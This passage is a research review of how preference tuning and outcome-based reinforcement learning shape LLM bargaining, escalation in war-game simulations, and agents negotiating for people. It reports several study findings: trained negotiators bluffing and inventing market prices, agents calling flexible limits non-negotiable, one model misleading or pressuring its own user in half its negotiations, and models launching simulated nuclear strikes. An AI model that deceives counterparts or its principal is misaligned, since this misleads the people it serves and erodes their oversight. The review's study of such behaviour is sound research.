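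Qian and colleagues call the cause of the models' behavior opaque, but they suggest three possible explanations. Training on cooperative conversations may have taught the models to avoid friction, the models may have lacked feedback about results, and they may have learned to be averse to unequal outcomes. The models date from 2024.

Later models have also settled early when haggling in words. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation over a beauty product listed at $70. The buyer, an open model tuned to follow instructions called Qwen3-30B-Instruct, had a private budget of $56. It opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it immediately offered its full $56. Across 128 test products, it captured 24% of the available gain in the deals it made. GPT-5.4 captured 44% when allowed to reason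 at length, not far below an even split.

A smaller Qwen model was even less guarded in tests reported in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026). As a buyer of goods listed on Craigslist, it revealed its private target price in 53% of its messages.

Tuned models vary a lot in how they bargain. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five of them, all given the same advice to open ambitiously and concede slowly. OpenAI's o3 was the toughest seller at the start, opening at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the others. It then conceded faster than any other seller, yet it got 77% of the available gain and closed 96% of the deals that could have benefited both sides.

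Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals of any buyer (86%) and got only 24% of the gain. If ratings do make models softer, models trained on them evidently still bargain very differently from one another.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* that models concede too much because RLHF trained them to be polite and cooperative. Hua and colleagues make a similar argument, but neither group tested this explanation.

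Other explanations fit some of the failures at least as well. In the multi-buyer study, a seller has several buyers and too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. Standard models tend to pursue the highest bidder without finding out whether someone else would pay more, a mistake a rude seller could easily make too. The Qwen buyer also offered more than its budget about 10% of the time, which looks more like a failure to follow instructions than too much courtesy.

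### Training on the result

Developers can also train a model on the outcome of a negotiation, without a rater. Like the groups already mentioned, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) did this in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, training seller models of four sizes to negotiate contracts with seven to ten issues. The table shows one result from each of four studies. In the table, "imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on example negotiations.

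| Study | Model | Training | Reward | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 30B, buyer | GRPO | Share of the available gain; 0 for no deal; −1 for offering over budget | Average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77 |
| Hua and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, Craigslist | Imitation, then PPO | Share of the gap between the buyer's target and the asking price | Average reward rose from 0.32 to 0.58 |
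| Tabacof and Joglekar | Gemma 4 31B, seller | GRPO | Value of the contract to the seller, from 0 to 1; −0.3 for no deal | Average score rose from 0.54 to 0.62 |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Qwen3 8B and 14B, both roles | Imitation, then GRPO | Following the rules, combined with the outcome | Imitation raised the share of the gain; GRPO lowered it but closed more deals |

PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms. The model negotiates many times, and training makes its choices more likely if the negotiation went better than expected and less likely if it went worse. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected result, while GRPO has the model attempt the same negotiation several times and uses the average result.

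This can produce firmness without anyone liking firmness. Suppose a model is selling the camera, which cost $600, to a buyer who would pay at most $850. The reward is the seller's share of the $250 between those two figures:

reward = (price − 600) / 250

The buyer offers $760. Accepting earns a reward of 0.64, while holding out earns 0.88 if the buyer agrees to $820 and nothing if the buyer leaves. If the model accepts in four attempts and holds out in four others, and all four buyers it refuses agree to $820, the average reward is 0.76, so training makes holding out more likely. If two of those buyers leave instead, holding out averages only 0.44, below the overall average of 0.54, so training makes accepting more likely.

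Holding out increases the average reward if it works more than 73% of the time. A penalty of 0.3 for a failed negotiation, as in Tabacof and Joglekar's reward, would raise the threshold to 80%. A developer can therefore make a model softer by increasing this penalty. The opponents matter just as much, because a model that trains against buyers who give in easily will learn to hold out.

The opponents in these studies were usually language models that had also been tuned. If ratings made those opponents soft, they could have indirectly helped make the trained models tough. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer against a copy of the original Qwen model, with which it reached a deal 92% of the time and earned an average reward of 0.77. The buyer's toughness carried over to GPT-5.4, a stronger opponent that it had not faced in training, but it reached a deal only 75% of the time and earned 0.41.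 As the buyer, GPT-5.4 reached a deal 91% of the time but earned less than half as much.

### Lower openings and firmer words

Liu and colleagues followed their buyer through 60 rounds of training. In the first 12, its opening offers fell sharply. Sellers then began to walk away, and the reward stopped rising for several rounds because many failed negotiations offset the occasional very cheap deal. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little and recovered the lost deals. After about round 30, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time it still closed around 90% of deals.

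The researchers attribute this last stage to better persuasion, but it could also reflect practice with one particular seller. The buyer's results against GPT-5.4 suggest that practice isn't the whole explanation. Against sellers told to beg for a higher price, the trained buyer earned 0.70, compared with GPT-5.4's 0.38, but it earned only 0.12 against sellers told to refuse nearly everything.

Negotiating over a $70 beauty product, the trained buyer opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and closed at $30. It told the seller, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." This was a bluff, since its budget was $56. Training rewarded the buyer for a low price whether or not its claims were true.

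Hua and colleagues measured the effect of imitation separately from that of the outcome reward. The table shows their buyers' average offers on Craigslist, converted to dollar amounts for a camera listed at $900 when the buyer's private target is $700.

| Buyer | Opening offer | Second | Third | Fourth | Openings below target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | $708 | $770 | $782 | $790 | 3% |
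| After imitation | $458 | $640 | $684 | $688 | 71% |
| After imitation and PPO | $404 | $554 | $656 | $702 | 78% |

Imitation produced most of the drop in opening offers, and it had to come before PPO. PPO alone didn't improve the model, because the model almost never tried a low opening and so had little chance to learn that one could work. Preference tuning is also unlikely to teach a model to open low if it almost never tries to.

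PPO lowered the early offers further, though the buyer ended up raising its offer by more in total than after imitation alone ($298 against $230). It also made the buyer's language firmer. After PPO, 13.3% of the buyer's Craigslist messages contained "final offer", "firm limit" or a similar phrase. A separate count of commitment language shows that the effect varied by task:

| Task | Firm messages, before | Firm messages, after PPO | Polite messages, before | Polite messages, after PPO |
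| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Craigslist | 3% | 23% | 53% | 51% |
| Job contract | 2% | 43% | 35% | 40% |
| Sharing camping supplies | 1% | 11% | 16% | 59% |
| Sharing books, hats and balls | 2% | 2% | 8% | 36% |

In the last task, a version trained by imitation used firm language in 23% of messages, while the version trained with PPO used it in 2%. So rewarding results doesn't always lead to firmer language. It also didn't make the models ruder, even though no one was rating their manners. Courtesy may have helped close deals with these opponents, so a model might learn to be polite even if raters didn't care about politeness.

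The trained models also became more selective about what they gave up. In one negotiation over camping supplies, the original model asked for all three food packages, then reduced its demand to one after a single refusal. The trained model insisted on at least two and conceded items it needed less. In job negotiations, the share of agreements that gave the worker their preferred workplace rose from 39% to around 70%. A model trained to arrange meetings scheduled 74% of them, compared with 92% for a model trained on a different task, but more than twice as many were at the best available time.

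This is closer to good bargaining than to stubbornness. But the Craigslist buyer also learned to cite market prices it had no way of knowing, which Hua and colleagues treat as a flaw. A reward based only on price does not penalize such inventions. Researchers can score honesty separately, as *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) does with an AI judge, but the scores then depend on the judge.

### Who pays for the gains

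A negotiator can earn a higher reward by taking more of the gain or by finding a better deal for both sides. Tabacof and Joglekar could distinguish the two because their contracts covered many issues. They trained their sellers against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them on two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

At the lower of two main learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model, the smallest seller gained almost nothing (0.001) and the largest gained 0.078. For the two largest sellers, the buyer lost about 90% of what the seller gained. At triple the learning rate, the buyer lost only about half of what the seller gained, and the two sides' combined value rose. The same reward can therefore produce both tougher and more efficient bargaining, and settings unrelated to anyone's tastes can change the balance between them. The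 researchers trained each version only once, so the figures could easily differ in another run.

At the higher rate, the two largest sellers also learned to open by proposing specific terms. The 12-billion-parameter seller did so in 77% of negotiations, up from 2%, and the largest did so almost every time, up from 26%. These openings heavily favoured the seller, but they may not have caused the gains, since the seller that improved most opened this way in only 21% of negotiations.

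Bergemann and colleagues found that training on outcomes can also make a model softer. Their models first learned to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled their share of the available gain but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then recovered many of the lost deals but lowered their share somewhat. The researchers trace this to a reward that didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance, which trained the models to close deals after imitation had trained them to hold out for good terms.

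### Isolating the effect of ratings

None of these training results shows how human ratings had already affected the models. Some of the papers call their starting models "base" or "untrained", but they were all instruction-tuned. A model that bargains harder after outcome training wasn't necessarily made soft by raters, because a true base model might bargain even worse than the instruction-tuned one.

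The usual comparison, between a base model and a finished one, makes it hard to isolate the effect of preference ratings because too much changes at once. Developers typically train on example answers, tune on preferences, and add safety training against harmful or dishonest behaviour. Any of these could affect bargaining. A model that won't invent a rival buyer may have learned honesty from safety training, regardless of whether raters preferred firm negotiators.

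Training on example answers alone can have a large effect in either direction. In Hua and colleagues' study, this training made the model open much lower as a Craigslist buyer. But when dividing camping supplies, the trained model gave away too much in 29% of games, up from 17% before training. A researcher who compared only the base model and the finished product could easily mistake such effects for the raters' influence.

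A better experiment would start from a model that has learned from example answers but has not yet had preference tuning. Researchers would train two copies of it on the same pairs of replies for the same number of steps. One copy would learn from the raters' choices, and the other from winners picked at random. Both would bargain as buyer and as seller, with the same instructions and opponents. The random copy would show the effect of the extra training alone, so any consistent difference between the two would come from the ratings.

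The researchers should record opening offers, concessions, threats, failed negotiations and tone separately, because a single toughness score would have missed most of what happened to o3 and the Craigslist buyer. Some of the opponents should be people or simple programs with fixed rules, so that the results don't depend entirely on how tuned models respond. A third copy, trained on the same ratings but with conversations about bargaining left out, would show whether preferences from ordinary chat carry over to bargaining.

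A rougher version would need no new training. The developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 have released copies of their models from each training stage, and Yang and colleagues have used them to measure sycophancy. Other researchers could have the same copies play the seller of a camera and see whether they accept $760 more or less often after preference tuning. They could then train the copies on prices and check whether any difference remains.

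## How tuned models behave in simulated crises and diplomacy

The voter experiments were about threats of war, which a camera seller never has to decide whether to make. Crisis simulations are closer to those experiments because a language model playing a national leader can threaten or stay quiet, and later fight or back down.

### The GPT-4 base model and tuned models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model play eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. Each day, every copy wrote its private reasoning, then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. It could also send messages.

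The researchers scored each action by its severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for neutral acts, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. A nation's daily escalation score is the sum of these points. The table shows the averages over ten simulations that began without a crisis. All the models except the GPT-4 base model had been trained with RLHF.

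| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average daily score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 base model | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.79 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |

GPT-3.5 and the base model had similar scores but behaved very differently. The published counts imply that GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions as the base model and that roughly half of its score came from posturing. Nuclear attacks account for more than half of the base model's score but only about 3% of GPT-3.5's.

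GPT-4 and its base model are the only matched pair. The difference between them suggests that OpenAI's tuning as a whole made the model much less violent, but, as with the base–tuned comparisons in bargaining, it doesn't show how much of the change came from the raters. The base model may simply have failed to follow the instructions. It also saw a shorter history of the game because the full history didn't fit in its memory, though the researchers' checks suggest this mattered little.

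Some of the base model's attacks may have reflected randomness more than aggression. It once justified a nuclear strike by writing "We have it! Let's use it." Random choices score as escalation on this scale because the penalties for severe actions are much larger than the credit for peaceful ones. A player that picked one of the six categories at random would average 17 points per action. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the same scenario with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and cut its average score by 48% just by making its choices less random.

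Even if raters did make GPT-4 more peaceful, that might not affect how it haggles. RLHF was partly meant to make these models less harmful, and a rater can mark down a nuclear strike as harmful without having a view on whether a seller should accept $820 for a camera.

Tuning also doesn't guarantee restraint, as GPT-3.5's results show. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that 12 newer models sometimes took catastrophic actions in simulations without being told to, and that stronger reasoning didn't prevent this.

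### Threats and concessions in nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives much more detail on threats and retreats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then publicly signaled an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender (−95) through a return to pre-crisis positions (0) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

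Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do X, we will do Y" but doesn't report how many the models carried out. The nearest measure is how often a player's action was within 50 points of its signal.

| Model | Turns played | Conditional threats | Action matched signal | Action milder than signal | Action harsher than signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 241 | 75.3% | 14.8% | 9.9% |
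| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 34 | 71.7% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 10 | 50.0% | 25.8% | 24.2% |

GPT-5.2 made nearly one threat per turn, far more than the other models, but it acted with the most restraint in games without a deadline. Claude threatened less, but when its actions rose above the lowest levels, they went further than it had signaled at least 60% of the time. A rater who saw only the public messages could easily mistake GPT-5.2 for the more dangerous opponent.

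Threatened opponents de-escalated on the next turn 27% of the time. Payne doesn't say how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, so we can't tell whether the threats made de-escalation more likely.

When models de-escalated, they did so by using less force. None chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or withdrawal, including a purely symbolic gesture. The mildest action they took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or 6.9%.

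Payne reports that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use, but this seems to count every action at 450 or above on the escalation ladder. Two of those actions are only threats against cities, though they rank above a limited nuclear strike, so the figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026), the university's own summary, describes the 95% as threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level that the simulation's random accidents raised to the maximum.

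Payne finds it puzzling that the models made no concessions. Payne suggests that training may have left them able to learn to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they may have reasoned that any concession would ruin their reputation.

The game's rules are a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and territory usually decides the winner. Suppose one side makes a nuclear threat (350). If the other returns to its pre-crisis positions (0), the gap is 350, and if it makes a minimal concession (−5), the gap is 355. The concession loses slightly more territory and gains nothing. The game also has no settlement that both sides might prefer to fighting on, so a model playing to win had little reason to concede, whatever raters had taught it.

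### A reputation to protect

Payne's prompts gave the models several reasons to save face. One leader was "image-conscious" and worried about looking weak, while the other had staked a reputation on defying the established powers. In the alliance scenario, allies had said that backing down would make them reconsider their security commitments. In another scenario, retreat would set off challenges around the world.

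The models repeated these concerns in their reasoning. Before a large nuclear escalation, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." This sounds like face-saving, but it also closely follows the consequences described in the prompt. Since every scenario penalized retreat, the study can't show whether models would avoid looking weak when it had no consequences.

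None of these simulations varied whether a leader's own public was watching. *Crisis-Bench* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it has models protect a reputation. Twelve models managed public relations for companies in 80 simulated crises and had to balance public trust against the company's market value. Some did badly because they revealed damaging private information too soon. But being too candid is different from being too stubborn, and the test doesn't compare the same crisis with and without an audience.

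Researchers could test face-saving directly by adapting the simpler game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), in which two fictional countries compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons. The researcher writes the first nine rounds, so the model makes a single decision, in the tenth. An adapted version could include a public threat in only some histories, as Tomz's survey did, and vary whether voters had heard it. If models attacked more often after threats, but only when voters knew about them, that would be good evidence of face-saving. Running the same test before and after preference tuning would show whether tuning had strengthened it.

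### Commitment and hedging in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players try to conquer a map of Europe. They negotiate in private before each round of moves and are free to break their promises, which makes the game a natural setting for studying commitments. However, Diplomacy players mostly need allies, whereas Payne's leaders faced a single enemy.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), Li, Ng and colleagues trained three open models on 18,420 human messages from periods in which players gained territory. Afterwards, the models seemed to make more explicit commitments and hedge less. One model's messages, for example, went from general expressions of friendship to detailed plans for attacking particular cities.

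This training used imitation rather than preference tuning, and the finding is weak evidence even about imitation because it comes from reading sample messages. Li and colleagues also counted words in a broad category that included commitment, authority and politeness. These words became slightly less common in one model and slightly more common in the other two.

The result is also odd because the same paper says that human players often hedge while models tend to sound certain, so copying people should have made the models hedge more. Perhaps successful players hedge less than others, but the researchers didn't train a comparison model on messages from unsuccessful periods.

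Across 4,000 games between humans, players who built more rapport tended to gain more territory, even after the researchers accounted for message length and other tactics. Those who offered more reassurance tended to gain less. Rapport may not have caused the gains, since players who are already winning may find it easier to build. The researchers didn't include threats in their list of tactics or test whether the trained models won more often.

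### Prompts, learned texts and tuning

Models might escalate because of their prompts, the human writing they learned from, or how developers tuned them. The evidence is strongest for prompts, because researchers can change them without changing the model.

Elbaum and Panter tested changes to the prompt on Mistral. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting lowered its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. A more neutral request to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others lowered the score by 28%, and a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered it by 8%. The largest effect is hard to dismiss, although they tested one small model and ran each version only ten times.

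Deadlines also seem to matter a lot. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models and crossed the 450 mark in only 17% of games. With a deadline, it won six of eight matches and crossed the mark in every game. The games with deadlines also had different stories, some of which warned of the country's destruction, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. But Touchent's game fits the pattern. The model decides in the final round, and GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack in at least 93% of runs in every version, including versions in which its side was already winning.

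Yet the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because models can behave very differently in the same situation. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini, they were threatening each other's cities within 16 turns.

Another possible explanation is the models' training data. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that models may reflect this emphasis. Nobody seems to have tested the idea directly, but Touchent's work gives it some indirect support. Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted in English, launched an unnecessary nuclear attack in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese.

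Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims. That is plausible, but Touchent couldn't inspect the training data, and developers' tuning may also work differently in different languages. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. The prompt's wording mattered too. Without instructions on how to reason, Claude launched in only 40% of the English runs.

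Payne suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, because raters reward diplomatic and harmless answers, and that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. All three models presumably went through some form of preference tuning, so tuning alone can't explain why only GPT-5.2 held back, although the companies may have given their raters different instructions.

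If raters did shape GPT-5.2's behaviour, they made it only partly conciliatory. It avoided force when it had time, but it threatened constantly and never offered a concession. Raters might produce this combination if they like firm language and dislike violence. The combination could equally come from Payne's prompts, which told leaders to look strong in a game where concessions were useless.

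## How people instruct and watch agents that bargain for them

The prompts in Payne's simulations told leaders to look strong, and anyone who sends an agent to sell a camera can give it similar instructions. A model that raters have made conciliatory may still turn down $820 if its owner tells it not to lower the price. An owner who watches the negotiation and can interrupt it may also change how the agent bargains, perhaps unintentionally.

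### What owners will authorise

In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they would let an agent use each of 17 bargaining tactics for them. People rated each tactic from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). The table shows the range of average ratings across three studies of Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk.

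| Type of tactic | Example | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tough bargaining | Opening with a demand far above what the owner hopes to get | 5.0–5.2 |
| Withholding information | Hiding the owner's real limit | 5.1–5.2 |
| Friendly emotion | Giving the opponent the impression that the agent likes them | 4.9–5.2 |
| Lying | Exaggerating the owner's alternatives | 3.5–3.8 |
| Hostile emotion | Showing anger to win concessions | 3.2–3.7 |

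The average owner would apparently let an agent ask $1,100 for the camera, hide that the owner would accept $750, and be charming throughout, but would hesitate to let it invent a rival buyer or pretend to be angry. People seem to want toughness on price much more than a tough tone.

Earlier experiments by Celso de Melo and colleagues suggested that acting through an agent makes people more conciliatory. According to Mell and colleagues, participants who programmed an agent to act for them treated others more fairly than participants who acted directly. One explanation is that people think more about general fairness when they decide in advance than when they are in the middle of a negotiation and trying to win it.

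In their own first study, Mell and colleagues found the opposite. They asked 741 people to imagine negotiating over something important, such as a car or a house. People who imagined programming an agent to negotiate were more willing to use deceptive tactics than those who imagined negotiating in person (4.17 compared with 3.86). A second study with 173 people found a similar gap, but it was small enough to be due to chance. The "deceptive" tactics included withholding information and showing hostile emotion as well as lying, and many people would consider it ordinary prudence to hide one's limit.

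Participants in the two sets of experiments also gave different kinds of instructions. De Melo's participants had to decide how their agent should respond to every possible offer, including each unfair split. Mell's participants only approved general tactics, which may be easier to excuse. Most people who instruct a language model write something general, such as "get me the best price you can", so Mell's results may be the better guide to what they would tolerate, although rating a list of tactics is quite different from writing a prompt.

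### The effect of one tough opponent

People's instructions can change after a single negotiation. *Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) first reported an experiment that the 2020 paper analysed again. In it, 190 people used the list of tactics to program an agent. They then spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with an agent that supposedly represented another participant. Afterwards they filled in the list again.

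The researchers designed four opponents. Two were tough, demanding nearly everything at first and then conceding gradually, and two made fair offers from the start. One of each pair was nice and the other nasty. If a participant complained, "Your offer sucks!", the nice fair agent apologised and asked what it had misunderstood. The nasty fair agent replied, "Well, so does your face!" None of the four lied or withheld information.

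| Willingness to authorise | Before tough opponent | After tough opponent | Before fair opponent | After fair opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying | 3.63 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.84 |
| Hostile emotion | 3.59 | 3.99 | 3.93 | 3.50 |
| All deceptive tactics | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.30 | 3.99 |

People who had faced a tough opponent became more willing to let their own agent lie, although nobody had lied to them. They did not become more willing to let it bargain hard, although every tough opponent had done so. The opponent's rudeness had no reliable effect on what people would authorise.

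The evidence for the combined measure is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The rise after tough opponents could be due to chance (p = 0.16), while the fall after fair ones was clearer (p = 0.03). The two changes differed significantly from each other (p = 0.02), but the people who met tough opponents happened to start with lower scores, so some of the difference may come from both groups drifting back towards the average.

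If the effect is real, toughness could spread without raters' influence. A buyer who meets an AI seller that opens with an absurd price might tell their own agent to bluff next time, and the next seller's owner might then do the same. Meeting a fair opponent could similarly lead people to tell their agents to bargain more fairly.

Tough agents also scored higher in this experiment, averaging 36.6 points to the fair agents' 32.0. Their human opponents averaged 24.7 points against tough agents and 30.0 against fair ones. The combined totals are almost the same, so the tough agents' extra points came mainly from their opponents. The agents' manners had no detectable effect on either side's score. The experiment's design favored toughness, though, because every agent without a deal made a generous last offer shortly before time ran out.

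### Advisers and delegates

Some owners will want to approve each move. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with 243 people, who played the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used to compare people with language models. Each person played three games in a group of three, with a different kind of AI help in each game. An adviser suggested a move before the person acted, a coach commented on the person's own idea, and a delegate made the move itself. The same model provided all three kinds of help, and players could decline it on any turn.

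The adviser was the favourite of 44% of participants and the delegate of 19%, but only the delegate significantly increased a group's total gain. The evidence that individuals earned more by delegating is weaker, and Zhu and colleagues call it suggestive.

The AI's proposals created more joint gain than people's own proposals in all three versions. But with an adviser or a coach, people often changed or ignored the suggestions and went back to trades like those they would have made alone. The delegate's advantage came from skipping this human revision. Players without its help also gained 21.6% more, so it didn't exploit them.

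A rater who compares two proposed trades is much like a player with an adviser. If raters also favour familiar-looking trades, tuning on their choices could teach a model to stop proposing better ones. The model would become less skilled more than it would become tougher or more conciliatory. Players couldn't send messages in this game, so the study provides no evidence about threats or tone.

### When the user stays involved

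In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent bargains differently when its user remains available. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, half with a user and half without. The games included selling a car, agreeing a service contract and dividing camping supplies. Both sides always used the same model, and only one side ever had a user.

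Without a user, the agent read a description of its principal's preferences and then bargained alone. If it had a user, it had to learn those preferences by asking. It could consult the user privately at any point and needed the user's consent to close a deal. The user never saw the agents' messages to each other. GPT-5.6 Terra simulated all the users, so the study measures how agents respond to a model playing a person.

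The agents with users were firmer overall than those without. Their opening offers were more extreme by 0.30 standard deviations on average, though this varied a lot between games. Their average concession was smaller in six of the seven games. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed one in 17.4% of negotiations, compared with 2.9% for agents without users. One user described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable".

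Agents with users made smaller concessions partly because they made more offers, 5.0 on average compared with 2.9 for the others. A seller who comes down from $900 to $820 over five offers makes four concessions of $20 each. Over 2.9 offers, the same $80 drop means an average concession of about $42. The first seller concedes more slowly, but both end up at the same price.

Pan and colleagues also tried two less active users. One replied "I'll leave it to you" to every question, and the other answered properly at first and then switched to that reply. A language model checked the transcripts for misconduct, such as false claims about earlier offers or made-up deadlines.

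| User | Change in payout | Misconduct towards the other side | Misconduct towards the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 2.6% | – |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Active at the start only | +7.0% | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% | 14.3% |

The extra money therefore came from what users told their agents, not from users' mere presence. But much of the misconduct appeared even when the user contributed nothing, and it did not raise the agents' payouts. Longer negotiations gave agents more chances to misbehave, but length explained only about a third of the increase in misconduct towards the other side.

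Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in half of its negotiations, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one case, an agent urged its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so. An agent can therefore be firm with its opponent while pushing its own user to settle.

Human representatives also bargain harder when they have to justify a deal to their constituents. The cause of the agents' firmness is unclear. The agents may have been trying to please their users, as sycophantic models do in ordinary chats. But an agent also has to keep bargaining when its user rejects a deal, and the simulated users may have asked for more than the written descriptions did. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the agent identical written preferences in every condition, removing the user's veto, and telling only some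 agents that their user will read the transcript.

### What toughness earns

Of the kinds of firmness in Pan and colleagues' study, extreme opening offers correlated most strongly with higher payouts (0.39), followed by small concessions (0.18) and claiming that a flexible preference was fixed (0.08). Payouts rose most in games about a single sum of money, by 36% when selling one item and 26% when splitting $100. They hardly changed in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where finding a good trade matters as much as holding out.

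The MIT negotiation competition mentioned earlier offers a larger test. It had 278 participants, whose agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the differences between them came mainly from their owners' instructions. In the final round, agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants assumed a ruthless agent would do best. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" did much better. Its owner told it to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal.

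Warm agents claimed less per deal but did better overall, probably because fewer of their negotiations failed. A failed negotiation earned nothing in the price-only games and few points in the others. The same trade-off applies to the camera, which cost the seller $600. A warm agent that sells it for $780 in 90% of attempts makes an average profit of $162 per attempt. A tough agent that gets $820 has to sell it at least 74% of the time to match that.

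The advantage of warmth is uncertain for two reasons. First, entrants chose their own style, so those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. Second, the opponents were all copies of one tuned model, GPT-4o mini. If raters had taught it to respond well to courtesy, warmth worked partly because of preference tuning, and it might work less well against a person or a model trained on prices. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

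Research on human sellers suggests the opposite. In *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (2019), Jeong, Minson and colleagues sent sellers the same opening offer in either warm or tough wording. The tough messages, which were mainly shorter and less polite, drew better counteroffers. In a laboratory version, people who had faced tough negotiators were about as satisfied as those who had faced warm ones. However, other people asked to predict the results expected warm wording to get the better price.

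The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Jeong and colleagues' negotiators were brief and firm about a price, while "The Art of the Deal" was openly ruthless in negotiations that often covered several issues. A seller can easily overlook one curt message. For preference tuning, the more important result may be that people guessed wrong in both cases. Many entrants expected ruthlessness to work on machines, but it did badly, and Jeong and colleagues' participants expected warmth to work on people, but it did worse than firmness. A rater judging which camera reply would earn more has to rely on the same intuitions.

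An agent whose manner people approve of also gets good results when its manner determines whether there is a deal at all, as it often did in the MIT competition. When a deal is likely either way, manner and results can be completely unrelated. In Mell and colleagues' experiment, the nice tough agent and the nasty tough agent earned about the same, while the nice fair agent earned less than either. A rater who judged these agents by their manners would have grouped the two nice ones together and not learned which earned more for its owner.

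## Changing what raters are asked and how their answers are combined

If ratings make a model too tough or too soft, its developer can change the question raters answer, what they see before answering, or the rule that combines their answers into a single score. In the camera sale, the same rater might well pick one reply when asked "Which reply do you prefer?" and another when asked "Which reply would leave the seller better off?"

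Raters already work under detailed instructions, but few outsiders can check how those instructions affect a model. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model along with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### How far instructions move raters

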